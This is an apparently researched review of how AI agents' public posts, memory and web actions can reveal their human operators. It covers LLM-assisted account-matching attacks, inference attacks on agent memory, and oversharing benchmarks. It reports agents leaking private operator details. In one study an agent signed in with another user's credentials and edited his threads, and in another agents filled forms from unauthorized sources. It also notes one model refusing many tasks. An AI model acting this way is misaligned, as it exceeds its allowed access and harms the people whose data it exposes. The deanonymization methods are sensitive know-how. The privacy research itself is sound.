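In the Calibrate step, the attacker gives each proposed match a confidence score and ignores any below a chosen cutoff. Raising the cutoff increases precision and lowers recall. The score can come straight from the model, or from a tournament in which a model compares proposed matches two at a time and picks the more plausible one. A tournament needs thousands of proposed matches, so it is of no use to someone looking for just one person.

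### Matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles

Lermen and colleagues started with 987 people's LinkedIn profiles and looked for their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. All 987 had linked to LinkedIn from Hacker News, but the researchers removed these links and other direct identifiers before the test. An attacker who already suspects someone would also search from a known person to an unknown account.

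For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table gives the share of people each method found. It also includes a Reddit test in which they split each user's history in two and tried to match the halves.

| Test | Required precision | Netflix method | Search only | With the later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
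| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 90% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 54.2% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 99% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 45.1% |
| Divided Reddit histories | 90% | 0.4% | 38.3% | 67.3% |
| Divided Reddit histories | 99% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 38.4% |

Embeddings alone were far better than the old method, but at 99% precision on Hacker News, most of the improvement came from having a model read the shortlist, which raised recall from 4.4% to 45.1%.

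The 45.1% recall is approximate, because one or two confident mistakes can change it a lot. It represents about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones alongside them. In their analysis of how the number of candidates affects the attack, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% recall for the same 89,000 accounts at the same precision. Both figures are hundreds of times higher than the Netflix method's.

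The attack weakened only gradually as candidates were added. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Luo and colleagues counted fewer than a quarter as many agents on Moltbook, so the number of accounts on a site like that would do little by itself to hide an operator's agent.

### How accumulated posts make matching easier

To see how much an attacker gains from each additional detail, Lermen and colleagues used discussions of films on Reddit. They took 9,781 people who had posted both in its largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. The system had to match the accounts using only opinions about films. It found 8.5% of people at 90% precision. How easy someone was to find depended heavily on the number of films they had mentioned in both places:

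| Films mentioned in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The table compares different people who happened to share more or fewer films, so it doesn't prove that mentioning a tenth film would make a given person that much easier to find. People who post a lot may also write longer and more revealing reviews. But we would expect this pattern, since each shared film rules out some of the other candidates.

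The table counts overlap between two accounts, not posts. An agent could publish a thousand posts about map projections without adding any overlap if its operator has never discussed them in public. But overlap can build up quickly when an agent posts often. Suppose 1 post in 200 contains a new detail that the operator has also mentioned elsewhere. A person who posts twice a day would take nearly three years to reach ten shared details, but an agent that posts every half hour would take six weeks.

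In the test with divided Reddit histories, the researchers split each person's comments by date and discarded a full year in between, so that the halves would not discuss the same news. Each half had at least 100 comments. The system tried to match 5,000 earlier halves to a pool of 10,000 later ones. Using the tournament to rank its answers, it found the right match for 67.3% of the earlier halves at 90% precision. About two-thirds of these people would have been linked to their old accounts if they had switched to a new name but kept the same habits and interests. An operator who replaces a persona with one that covers the same subjects takes a similar risk.

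Narayanan and Shmatikov described this problem in 2008. Once someone has tied a set of film ratings to a person's real name, discussing those films under any new pseudonym gives others a way to connect the pseudonym to that person.

Lermen and colleagues also estimated how well the Reddit attack would work with a million candidates. They measured recall with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, drew a straight line through the results on a logarithmic scale, and extended it. This gives about 35% recall at 90% precision. A similar calculation for LinkedIn and Hacker News gives about 45%. They call the estimate coarse, and it should not be given much weight, because the Reddit line is based on only three points and extends to a pool 100 times larger than any they tested. However, nothing in the measured range suggests that the attack would suddenly stop working at a particular pool size.

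### When most accounts have no match

In the results so far, every account to be matched had a partner among the candidates. Precision drops when many accounts have no partner, as in the earlier example of 10,000 agents and a list that included only 100 of their operators.

To calculate the drop, suppose that M of the queries have a match among the candidates and N do not. Lermen and colleagues use four quantities:

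- π is the share of queries that have a match, M / (M + N).
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of the M matchable queries for which the attacker names the right person. It is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of the M matchable queries for which the attacker names a wrong person.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of the N unmatchable queries for which the attacker names anyone at all.

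The attacker makes M × TPR correct guesses. The wrong guesses number M × FMR among people who have a match and N × FPIR among people who don't. Precision is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of all guesses. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by M + N turns M into π and N into 1 − π, which gives

Precision = πTPR / (πTPR + πFMR + (1 − π)FPIR).

An attacker might, for example, have a TPR of 0.30, an FMR of 0.02 and an FPIR of 0.001. This attacker would find 30% of the people who can be found and name somebody for only 1 in 1,000 of those who can't.

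| Share of queries with a match (π) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 72% |
| 0.001 | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 3% |

At π = 0.001, a million queries would include 1,000 that have a match. The attacker would name 300 of these correctly and 20 incorrectly. The other 999,000 would produce 999 false names, so only 300 of the 1,319 names would be correct. This share is lower because far more of the queries have no match, even though the attack's error rates are unchanged.

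Lermen and colleagues report that when only one query in 10,000 had a match, their attack still found about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision. This seems to conflict with the table because the table keeps the same cutoff in every row, whereas an attacker who knows that matches are rare can demand much stronger evidence before naming anyone. A stricter cutoff loses most of the correct answers but can remove nearly all of the false ones. The people still identified are those whose two accounts share something very unusual.

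This works only with an extremely strict cutoff. With 9% recall and one match per 10,000 queries, the attacker gets 9 correct answers per million queries, and 90% precision allows only 1 wrong answer per million. Lermen and colleagues had only 5,000 unmatchable queries to test. A single false name among them would have been a rate of 200 per million, so the result requires that the attack made no such mistake at that cutoff. But if the true rate were 1 in 5,000, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes in 5,000 tries, and the real precision would be about 4%. The experiment is good evidence that some people remain easy to recognize under a strict cutoff, but it is too small to establish 90% precision when matches are that rare. It also tested only versions of the attack without the tournament, which would have required many expensive repeat runs.

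Attackers can improve their odds by choosing whom to compare. A journalist who knows that an operator attended a particular workshop, and has posts by everyone who was there, starts with a π close to 1. Someone who compares every agent on a site against a list of one company's employees starts with a tiny π and should expect mostly false names unless the cutoff is very high. In Wen and Li's tests, when the right person appeared in the search results but a model gave a wrong answer, 81.6% of those answers named a specific person.

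### Would it work on an agent's account?

None of the accounts in Lermen and colleagues' experiments belonged to an agent. The Hacker News users had not been trying to hide. Each pair of Reddit accounts was one real account split in two, and two halves of an account resemble each other more than a main account and a secret one would.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that their recall figures may be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary profiles, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about them. This is plausible for similar accounts and the same model, but less safe to assume across models. In Wen and Li's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it reported very high confidence but only 44% when it reported high confidence, while the strongest setups had much smaller gaps. A confidence cutoff that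 works for one model can therefore produce many false names with another.

Some of the content in an agent's posts may come from its operator, but the rest comes from the model, the persona file and whatever the agent has been reading. If a model repeatedly brings up the same topics for thousands of operators, the Extract stage would record an interest in those topics as a trait of each operator. The resulting descriptions would look more alike, and some would fit other people who happen to share those interests. Researchers have begun to measure how much operators influence their agents' posts on Moltbook.

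It is also unclear how much of the attack depends on memory. Language models were probably trained on most of Hacker News and Reddit. Lermen and colleagues found that their results improved when models reasoned more, and take this as a sign that memory can't be the whole explanation. Later work weakens that argument. Desai and colleagues found that extra reasoning also helps a model recall people who are barely familiar to it. For Reddit users whom Claude Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, its accuracy at naming the writer of a comment rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort, without web access. Wen and Li found that three downloadable models could identify 15% to 28% of the interviews in their study without searching.

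The test closest to an operator's situation used the instructions people give their agents. Some services forward requests to a model provider without the customer's name or network address. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the provider could still recognize a customer by comparing anonymous conversations with earlier ones whose author it knew. The researchers used nearly 4,000 conversations between developers and coding agents, and more than 170,000 conversations with OpenAI's chat models. They removed file paths, web addresses, GitHub usernames and repository names from the coding data.

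Comparing embeddings linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for about 50% to 75% of the developers and up to 10% of the chat users. Rewriting the prompts made little difference. Developers may be easier to match because they keep returning to the same projects. If an operator opens a new account with the same provider and has the new agent continue familiar work, the provider could recognize the operator by making a similar comparison. Nothing in the study suggests that any provider does this.

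The result for developers comes from only about 30 people known to the simulated provider, and from a fairly loose cutoff. At that cutoff, the provider also mistook 10% of strangers for people it knew. If a forwarding service's customers included those 30 developers and 1,000 strangers, the provider would correctly recognize 15 to 23 of the developers and wrongly recognize about 100 of the strangers.

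## Do agents' public posts resemble and reveal their operators?

Most of the agents that posted on Moltbook in its first week had a public link to their operator's Twitter/X account. Luo and colleagues used those links to test whether agents' posts resemble their own operators' writing, a tendency they call behavioral transfer. They found a real but weak resemblance. They also found that about a third of the agents had revealed personal information about their operators.

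### How similar are they?

Luo and colleagues studied the 10,659 agents whose operators had at least one usable tweet. They collected up to ten recent tweets per operator, leaving out retweets, replies and the standard tweet used to claim an agent. The agents had written 44,588 posts, but about 61% of the agents had posted only once or twice.

The researchers scored every operator and every agent on 43 features. Nearly half are rates per 1,000 words, such as the rate of words about cryptocurrency, words about loyalty or the pronoun "they". The rest include sentiment scores, average sentence length and the number of question marks per post. For each feature, they ranked the operators and the agents separately and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A positive correlation for cryptocurrency means that operators who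 tweet about it more than others tend to have agents that post about it more than other agents.

| Group | Features | Statistically significant | Median correlation | Strongest significant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 6 | 5 | 0.101 | Cryptocurrency, 0.166 |
| Values | 7 | 6 | 0.043 | Political leaning, as rated by a language model, 0.061 |
| Affect (mood) | 12 | 10 | 0.064 | Negative wording, 0.153 |
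| Style | 18 | 16 | 0.077 | Share of capital letters, 0.174 |

Of the 43 features, 37 showed a statistically significant correlation, but with more than 10,000 pairs, even a tiny correlation is significant. The largest was 0.174, which means that operators' ranks account for about 3% of the variation in their agents' ranks.

Ten tweets give a limited picture of a person, so the real resemblance may be stronger. Among operators with the full ten tweets, the agent-operator correlation for cryptocurrency was 0.219. Luo and colleagues say that one person's style correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15 across platforms. The comparison is shaky because the work they cite for this figure is about how speakers in a dialogue adapt to each other. If the figure did apply, it would make the agents look impressively similar to their operators.

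Moltbook's early users talked a lot about AI and cryptocurrency, so unrelated operators and agents might resemble each other. To rule this out, the researchers randomly reassigned agents to operators 10,000 times. The same 37 features were more alike in the real pairs than in the shuffled ones. The researchers also compared embeddings of each operator's and agent's text. The average similarity was 0.287 for real pairs and 0.205 for random ones.

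*Form Without Function* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that agents "rarely inherit their creator's identity". It found that operators' X bios and their agents' Moltbook bios shared only 1.9% of their vocabulary. But bios are very short, and by the same measure the agents' bios shared only 2.3% of their vocabulary with the agents' own posts. The low overlap between bios therefore doesn't rule out a faint resemblance between agents' posts and operators' tweets. The study also found that 10.8% of agents had names that echoed their operator's X handle, which would help an observer identify the operator far more than any writing habit.

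### Configuration or accumulated context?

An agent could come to resemble its operator because the operator wrote a persona file that gives it certain interests and a certain tone, or it might pick these up from the chats, files and tasks of everyday use. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes a very active Moltbook agent, eudaemon_0, whose main job was to build a security tool for use between agents. On Moltbook, it posted mostly about how agents can trust one another.

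An operator who wants to stay separate from an agent can remove a resemblance caused by the persona file by rewriting the file in an afternoon. If the resemblance comes from everyday use, the operator needs a second agent that never does the everyday work.

Luo and colleagues think accumulated context fits their results better. Their first argument is that 33 of the 37 significant features remained significant among the roughly 5,300 agents with no public bio, with correlations about as large as before. This rules out the bio as the main cause, but not the private persona file, SOUL.md. The agent writes its own bio when it registers, so an agent with an empty bio may still have a detailed persona file.

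Luo and colleagues also found that agents and operators who were more alike in one group of features tended to be more alike in the others. The correlations between groups averaged 0.092, ranging from 0.027 for topics and affect to 0.224 for affect and style. They argue that this is evidence against operators configuring one trait at a time, because an agent that matched its operator's topics would then not necessarily match the operator's mood or style. They acknowledge that a single comprehensive persona file could produce the same pattern. An instruction such as "Write like me, and here are some of my posts" would affect all the features at once.

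The researchers also tested whether shared topics explain the other similarities, since people who discuss cryptocurrency may also write in a particular way. In this third test, they shuffled agents only among pairs that mentioned the same combination of topics. Of 30 other features that had been significant, 28 remained significant.

The researchers report no check that separates out the effect of language. An operator who tweets in Japanese probably has an agent that posts in Japanese. Their cleaning step deletes Japanese characters, so both would score close to zero on most of the English word lists and look alike. That resemblance would be real and useful to an observer, but the agent could produce it without having learned anything subtle about its operator.

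The direction of influence is also less certain than Luo and colleagues suggest. They argue that the tweets came before the agents' posts, so the operator must have influenced the agent. But they collected each person's latest tweets on February 7, including any written after the agent started posting, so some operators may have been tweeting about what their agents had just said.

### Were the agents really agents?

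Some posts may sound like their operators because the operators wrote them. Operators could post directly using the same access tokens that Moltbook's open database exposed.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who steps in makes them irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean, and took a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5 and 54.8% had a ratio above 1.

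Luo and colleagues used the same upper cutoff to remove 2,142 agents, and 32 of the 37 features remained significant. They describe this as dropping a fifth of the sample, but the ratio requires at least three posts, and only 4,197 of their agents had that many. The test therefore removed about half of the agents it could assess, while the 6,462 with too few posts stayed in the sample untested. A second filter, based on signs such as long silences and few posts at night, removed 942 agents and left 36 features significant.

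Timing does not reliably show whether posting is automated. *Form Without Function* found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, and took it as a sign of automation because many of them acted several times a minute. Luo and colleagues also note that posts were spread almost evenly over the day, as automated posts would be. Thousands of people in different time zones could also produce a fairly even spread.

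Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that better tools won't show whether an agent wrote a post on its own, because an operator could have privately instructed it to write exactly the same post. A very fast reaction to a news event suggests that no human was involved, but a slow one doesn't show whether a human was.

### What the agents disclosed

Luo and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small language model, check each of the 44,588 posts for six kinds of personal information about the human operator. They told it to ignore whatever the agent said about itself and to answer "no" when uncertain. They then discarded anything that the agent's public bio already disclosed. The model flagged 9,601 posts, and the main results use only the 6,220 it flagged with high confidence.

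| Information about the operator | Share of agents that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Job, employer or profession | 27.3% |
| City, country or time zone | 12.1% |
| Family and relationships | 6.1% |
| Daily routine | 4.6% |
| Money | 4.0% |
| Health | 1.0% |
| Any of these | 34.6% |

Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They rejected 12.0% of the high-confidence flags and 41.1% of the lower-confidence ones, and found disclosures in 6 of 361 posts that the model had not flagged. Applying these rates to all the posts gives about 8,000 with a disclosure, or 18%, so the 14% in the main results is probably too low.

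The reviewers could confirm that a post made a claim about the operator, but not that the claim was true. A language model can invent an operator's job, children and morning routine, and an observer who believed these details would look for the wrong person.

"Sensitive information" also covers a wide range here. Most of the disclosures concerned work, and one published example says only that the agent helps its operator with Android development. Other examples describe a serious illness or a financial collapse. One gives the operator's time zone, mentions children and names an app the operator had made. The app's name could be enough to identify the operator.

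It is hard to tell how many of these disclosures the operators would have objected to. A different model classified 47.4% of the disclosing posts as negative or mocking. Luo and colleagues think this would be difficult to explain if the operators had chosen to share the information. But an agent can complain about a job without embarrassing anyone, and it may have been following an instruction in its persona file to talk about its human. More persuasive are three cases in which agents described private matters, including health, legal or money problems, that appeared nowhere in the operators' few tweets.

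Zerhoudi and colleagues found private information in a higher share of posts, 26.8% of 370,737 on Moltbook. They searched for text patterns and counted credentials and location data as well as the operator's identity. Pattern matching can't distinguish the operator's home city from a city in a news story, so the two figures measure different things. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that agents also published API keys, apparent passwords, and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases.

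Luo and colleagues then asked whether agents that resemble their operators more also disclose more. They combined all 43 features into one similarity score for each agent-operator pair. After controlling for factors such as the number and length of posts, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 1.32-percentage-point higher chance of disclosure, or 35.9% compared with the average of 34.6%.

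This difference is small, and how much an agent posts matters more. In the same regression, an agent with four posts is about 5 percentage points more likely to have disclosed something than a similar agent with two. Among agents with at least five posts, 47.9% had disclosed something, and all of this happened within a week.

The link between resemblance and disclosure may also be partly circular. If an agent posts that its operator writes Python code, the post discloses an occupation and uses two words from the software development list. If the operator tweets about code too, the pair will score as more alike. The data can't show that resemblance leads to disclosure.

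### Resemblance is not identification

Agents clearly resemble their operators on average in the embedding test, but the resemblance may be nearly useless for identifying a particular agent's operator. Real pairs scored 0.083 higher on average than random pairs, while scores among the real pairs had a standard deviation of 0.171. If random pairs vary as much and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an agent's true operator would score higher than only about 63% of strangers. Among the 10,659 operators in the study, roughly 3,900 strangers would then score higher than the true operator. Luo and colleagues report an effect size of 96 for this test, which measures how reliably the average of all real pairs exceeds the average of shuffled pairs.

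The separate features don't do better. Two normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ share, on average,

−½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information.

For the share of capital letters, this comes to 0.02 bits. Adding up all 43 features as if they were independent gives about 0.2 bits, but an observer needs 13.4 bits to single out one of 10,659 people. These figures are rough because the features overlap and few follow a bell curve, but the shortfall is far too large for that to matter.

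Even a much better score, one that ranked the true operator above 90% of strangers, would still leave about 100,000 candidates in a pool of a million.

However, this doesn't show that the agents would be hard to link to their operators. The 43 features were designed to compare groups of people, and a count of words about software wouldn't reveal an interest in medieval map projections. The matching system that Lermen and colleagues built relies on that kind of rare detail, so the disclosures could help it a great deal. If an agent names its operator's city, and 1 in 1,000 of the candidates live there, that fact alone gives 10 bits of information, about 50 times as much as all 43 features together.

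A direct test would hide the links between agents and operators and have an attacker try to recover them. For each agent, the attacker would rank all the operators using only the agent's posts, and could decline to answer. The researchers would first remove names and handles, and would include agents whose operators were not among the candidates, because those agents drive precision down. Repeating the test with all explicit disclosures deleted would show how much interests and style contribute. A controlled version could give each volunteer two agents, one for everyday errands and one that knew only its persona file. If the attacker could link only the first to the volunteer, accumulated context would be the cause.

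No published study appears to have run this experiment as of early December 2026. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) traces agents to their owners, but its method uses markers planted in what the agent reads and requires the vendor's help to detect them.

The Moltbook data are a convenient starting point but not a good model of an operator in hiding. Everyone in Luo and colleagues' sample was publicly linked to their agent, so they had little reason to keep information from the agent. The sample left out anyone who verified an agent with a burner account and never tweeted anything else from that account. There may have been many such people, since *Form Without Function* reports that 71.1% of linked X accounts had a default picture and no bio. Careful operators would probably be harder to link to their agents than those in the sample. But an agent that posts for a year gives an observer far more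 material than one that has posted twice.

### Memory shared between personas

When an operator's personas share a memory, facts can also pass from one persona to another. Suppose one operator runs Tessel, which fixes mapping software, and Marrowby, which reviews recipes, from the same OpenClaw folder. While working on a recipe, the agent notes that the operator is allergic to celery. A week later, that note is in its context when it blogs about a mapping conference as Tessel, and it complains about the celery soup. An observer who reads both blogs now has an unusual fact that connects them.

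*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls this cross-context information leakage. In its example, an agent finds an administrator's password while fixing a database on Monday and uses it for an unrelated job on Friday. Most tests of agents would miss this because they erase the agent's memory between tasks. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) identifies only two benchmarks that directly measure whether memories leak from one area of a person's life into another.

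The closest measurements come from agents that serve several people. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test that plants private facts in one user's files, such as a half-completed loan application named form.txt. The test then checks whether the agent opens the file, whether the fact enters that user's memory, and whether it reaches another user's memory. An operator could check two personas the same way.

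An agent can also use the wrong person's credentials. In an experiment from *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), an agent working for a user called Denise found another user's login in its memory, signed in as that user, Norman, and edited 54 of his threads. In another run, a note in its memory identified the password as Norman's. The agent tried it with Denise's username, failed, and then looked up her password. If Tessel mistakenly signed in with Marrowby's login, it would publish a post about mapping software on the recipe blog, and deleting the post might come too late.

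A fact in an agent's memory can also affect text that never mentions it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the memories of a set of personas and had it do routine writing tasks. They then trained a small model to infer 15 facts about the personas, such as health conditions and financial events, from the resulting text. It detected 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent. A language model that looked only for facts stated or implied in the text detected 8% of the present facts and wrongly reported 2% of the absent ones.

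So the text contained faint traces of the memories. If 1 person in 10 had a particular illness, only about 18% of the small model's positive answers would be right. The attacker also needs access to the same model beforehand to learn what the traces look like.

In a related experiment, Fairoze and colleagues found that strict instructions to protect a secret number made a model leak more information about it. When the model had a one-line order, their decoder guessed the digits no better than chance. When it had a long confidentiality policy, the decoder guessed 64% of them correctly. They propose that the model reveals the protected digits by avoiding them. An operator who lists exactly what an agent must never mention may run a similar risk.

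An observer who can talk to an agent may learn more from its choices. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attack that uses only ordinary requests. For example, the attacker might ask for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet. If the agent suggests vegetarian places, the attacker asks again to see whether the choice recurs, then asks the agent to arrange catering. Another vegetarian choice supports the idea that the agent has a note about its user's diet, while a steakhouse would count against it.

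On standard benchmarks, this attack recovered what the agents had stored about their users with an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier method. On three commercial memory services, loaded with the histories of invented people and limited to three requests each, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.18.

The attack finds traits rather than names, and the researchers did not use it to compare two personas. But an observer who suspected that Tessel and Marrowby had the same memory could make the same open-ended requests to both. If both chose vegetarian food, that would be weak evidence, because many people are vegetarian. The evidence would be considerably stronger if both also avoided celery, which is less common.

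## What does an agent give away while carrying out a task?

An agent that shops for someone has to give the shop some information. For example, it can't search for glucose test strips without suggesting that somebody has diabetes. The agent may also have information about its operator's recent divorce, which the shop doesn't need. Disclosing the divorce would be oversharing, which means revealing operator information that the task doesn't require. An agent can overshare information even when nobody is trying to extract it.

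Most studies of oversharing rely on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which people shared it. For example, the norms of medicine allow a patient to describe an illness to a doctor, who would break those norms by repeating the description to the patient's employer.

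Benchmarks based on contextual integrity measure whether a disclosure was appropriate, which isn't enough for an operator who is hiding their identity. These benchmarks can miss facts that are harmless in themselves but narrow the search for the operator. For example, mentioning a time zone on a mapping forum breaks no norm, but it can still help someone work out who the operator is.

### Typing, clicking and scrolling

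Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLAGE*, studied what agents reveal to ordinary shopping sites that are not attacking them. They separate what an agent types from what it does on the page, and explicit disclosures from ones that an observer has to infer. An agent shopping for test strips could reveal its operator's divorce in four ways:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Typed content | Searches for "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" | Searches for "blood glucose for single mom" |
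| Behavior | Clicks a filter labeled "Recently Divorced" | Scrolls through party supplies for single mothers |

A shop can log all of these. A safeguard that checks only what the agent types would miss the bottom row.

The researchers invented shoppers with ten attributes each and decided by hand which attributes the shopping task required. They presented each shopper's details as a chat, a forwarded email or a plain request. With 30 shoppers per style on each of Amazon and eBay, this made 180 tasks. They ran every task on two agent frameworks, Browser Use and AutoGen, with each of three OpenAI models, making 1,080 runs. Another model judged each step.

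Every combination overshared. Roh and colleagues' main finding is that agents disclosed about five times as much through behavior as through typing, but that ratio comes from explicit disclosures by GPT-4o in Browser Use on Amazon. The same model's other results vary widely:

| Site and framework | Explicit disclosures through behavior | Explicit disclosures through typing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Browser Use | 905 | 182 |
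| Amazon, AutoGen | 223 | 4 |
| eBay, AutoGen | 342 | 46 |
| eBay, Browser Use | 28 | 58 |

With the other two models, o3 and o4-mini, the ratio for Browser Use on Amazon was below two to one. Implicit disclosures came more often from typing than from behavior. In the setting that produced the fivefold ratio, GPT-4o made 325 implicit disclosures by typing and 45 through behavior, and including them lowers the ratio to 1.9 to one. Clicks reveal a lot, but how much depends on the site, the software and the model.

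Many of the disclosures were also mild. The shopper who needs test strips asks for ones with Bluetooth that sync with her iPhone. The researchers classed this detail as irrelevant, so they counted an agent that clicked on a Bluetooth product as oversharing, although some shoppers would say it was doing its job. They report that all three models were good at keeping health information out of search queries but included lifestyle preferences. The judge could also read the agent's notes and next goal, which a shop can't see, so it may have counted some hints that no shop would see.

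In a test with 13 shoppers, Roh and colleagues added an instruction telling the agent not to use irrelevant information, and disclosures rose from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions. They suggest that the instruction drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore. The test was too small to show that such instructions usually increase disclosures.

Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started worked better and also helped it finish the task. Task success rose by as much as 17.9 percentage points, from 82.1% to 100%, and fell in only one of 12 settings. The paper also reports an overall rise from 73.4% to 99.4% for Browser Use, but its detailed figures imply a starting point of about 92%.

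Commercial products differed too. The researchers gave three AI browsers ten requests full of personal details. They saw no oversharing by ChatGPT Atlas or Brave's assistant, but Perplexity's Comet pasted an entire forwarded email, including the writer's history of trauma, into the search box of a therapist directory.

### How an extra detail shrinks the anonymity set

Each of the four ways of revealing the divorce reduces the number of people who could be the operator, even though none gives the shop a name. Suppose the agent compares prices from a burner account and asks about delivery to a town with 200,000 adults. The shares in this table are invented, and each applies to the people who fit all the rows above it.

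| What the shop learns about the operator | Share of remaining people | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Needs glucose test strips | 1 in 10 | 20,000 |
| Divorced in the past year | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| Is a single mother | 1 in 4 | 50 |
| Wants products that work with an iPhone | 1 in 2 | 25 |

The agent had to reveal the first fact to do its job. The other three revealed 9.6 bits of information, cutting the anonymity set from 20,000 people to 25. Even the phone preference halved the set. A shop might find only one of those 25 people among its named customers, and an acquaintance who learned the same four facts might recognize the operator immediately.

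But a click is weaker evidence than a statement, because people buy divorce-party supplies for friends and agents click by mistake. If only half of those who use the "Recently Divorced" filter are divorced, a shop that rules out everyone who isn't divorced will, half the time, rule out the person it is trying to identify.

If the agent places an order, the shop doesn't need its clicks and scrolls to identify the operator, because it has a delivery address. Clicks and scrolls matter more when the agent only browses. Normally only the site and its analytics companies can see them, whereas anyone can read what the agent writes in public.

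### What agents put in their messages

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and an online shop. Each of the 246 tasks came with a conversation or document that mixed facts the agent needed with private ones. In one task, an agent read a chat between coworkers and approved a code change as instructed, but its comment also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

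The share of tasks with a leak ranged from about 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Models leaked more when they wrote longer texts. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An operator whose agent writes blog posts is therefore more exposed than one whose agent only fills a shopping cart, as the disclosures on Moltbook also suggest.

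A model that answers questions about privacy well doesn't necessarily protect it. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether sharing the private facts was acceptable, it scored 91.5%, but as an agent it avoided leaks in only 63.8% of tasks. They report a similarly large gap for all five models they compared. However, the figures they list as privacy scores in that comparison match the models' task-completion rates. With the privacy scores from their main results, the gap remains for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and reverses for two Llama models. The Llama models also completed only 30% to 40% of the tasks, and an agent that never posts its comment has less chance to leak anything.

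### Do newer models overshare less?

The models in these two studies date from 2023 to 2025. Some newer models do much better, but others do worse than almost every model in the older tests.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents access to a simulated set of personal apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each of 117 scenarios asked for an everyday message and specified what it should include and leave out. On average, the agents leaked information in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Gemini was also the best at including the required information, so an operator who chose an agent for its competence could get the one that leaked most often.

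These percentages are useful for ranking the agents but don't predict how often they leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych used an automated search to select scenarios that had made other models leak. Refusals also complicate the ranking. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused to act in 41.9%. It leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios it attempted.

Even Opus 4.7 leaked more when it had to operate the apps itself. It leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message. In one, the user asked it to check a to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, an update on what remained. It sent all 12 items, including entries about a vet and a dry cleaner. The request was ambiguous, but a human assistant would probably have guessed that Nora wanted only the work items.

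Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, ran five models on 389 tasks using real email, chat and calendar software filled with invented data. GPT-5.4 leaked private information in the fewest tasks (33.4%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the most (58.8%). The average was 46.8%, and a general reminder about privacy lowered it only to 43.0%.

More specific instructions worked better. Goel and Gurevych had three models follow rules such as naming the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. Their three sets of rules reduced the leak rate among attempted tasks from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents also included more of the required information. In AgentDAM, the number of tasks in which at least one model leaked fell from 162 to 73 when the prompt listed sensitive categories and gave worked examples. Roh and colleagues' instruction, which backfired, was a single vague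 sentence. Its vagueness may explain the difference, but their agents were also browsing live shops, where every click could count as a disclosure.

### When someone asks

An outsider can get more from an agent by asking it questions. A web form does this without any trickery when it requests something the operator did not provide. A person might leave the field blank, but an agent trying to finish the task may search other files or accounts for the answer. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. Across three frameworks and six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of unauthorized disclosure averaged about 37%. Some of the disclosed information was about other people, such as relatives and travel companions.

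In those tests, the site's guidance also encouraged agents to fill in optional fields with whatever they had come across while searching. Explicitly restricting the agents to approved sources helped only partly. They then completed 30% of tasks, and still disclosed something unauthorized in 77% of those.

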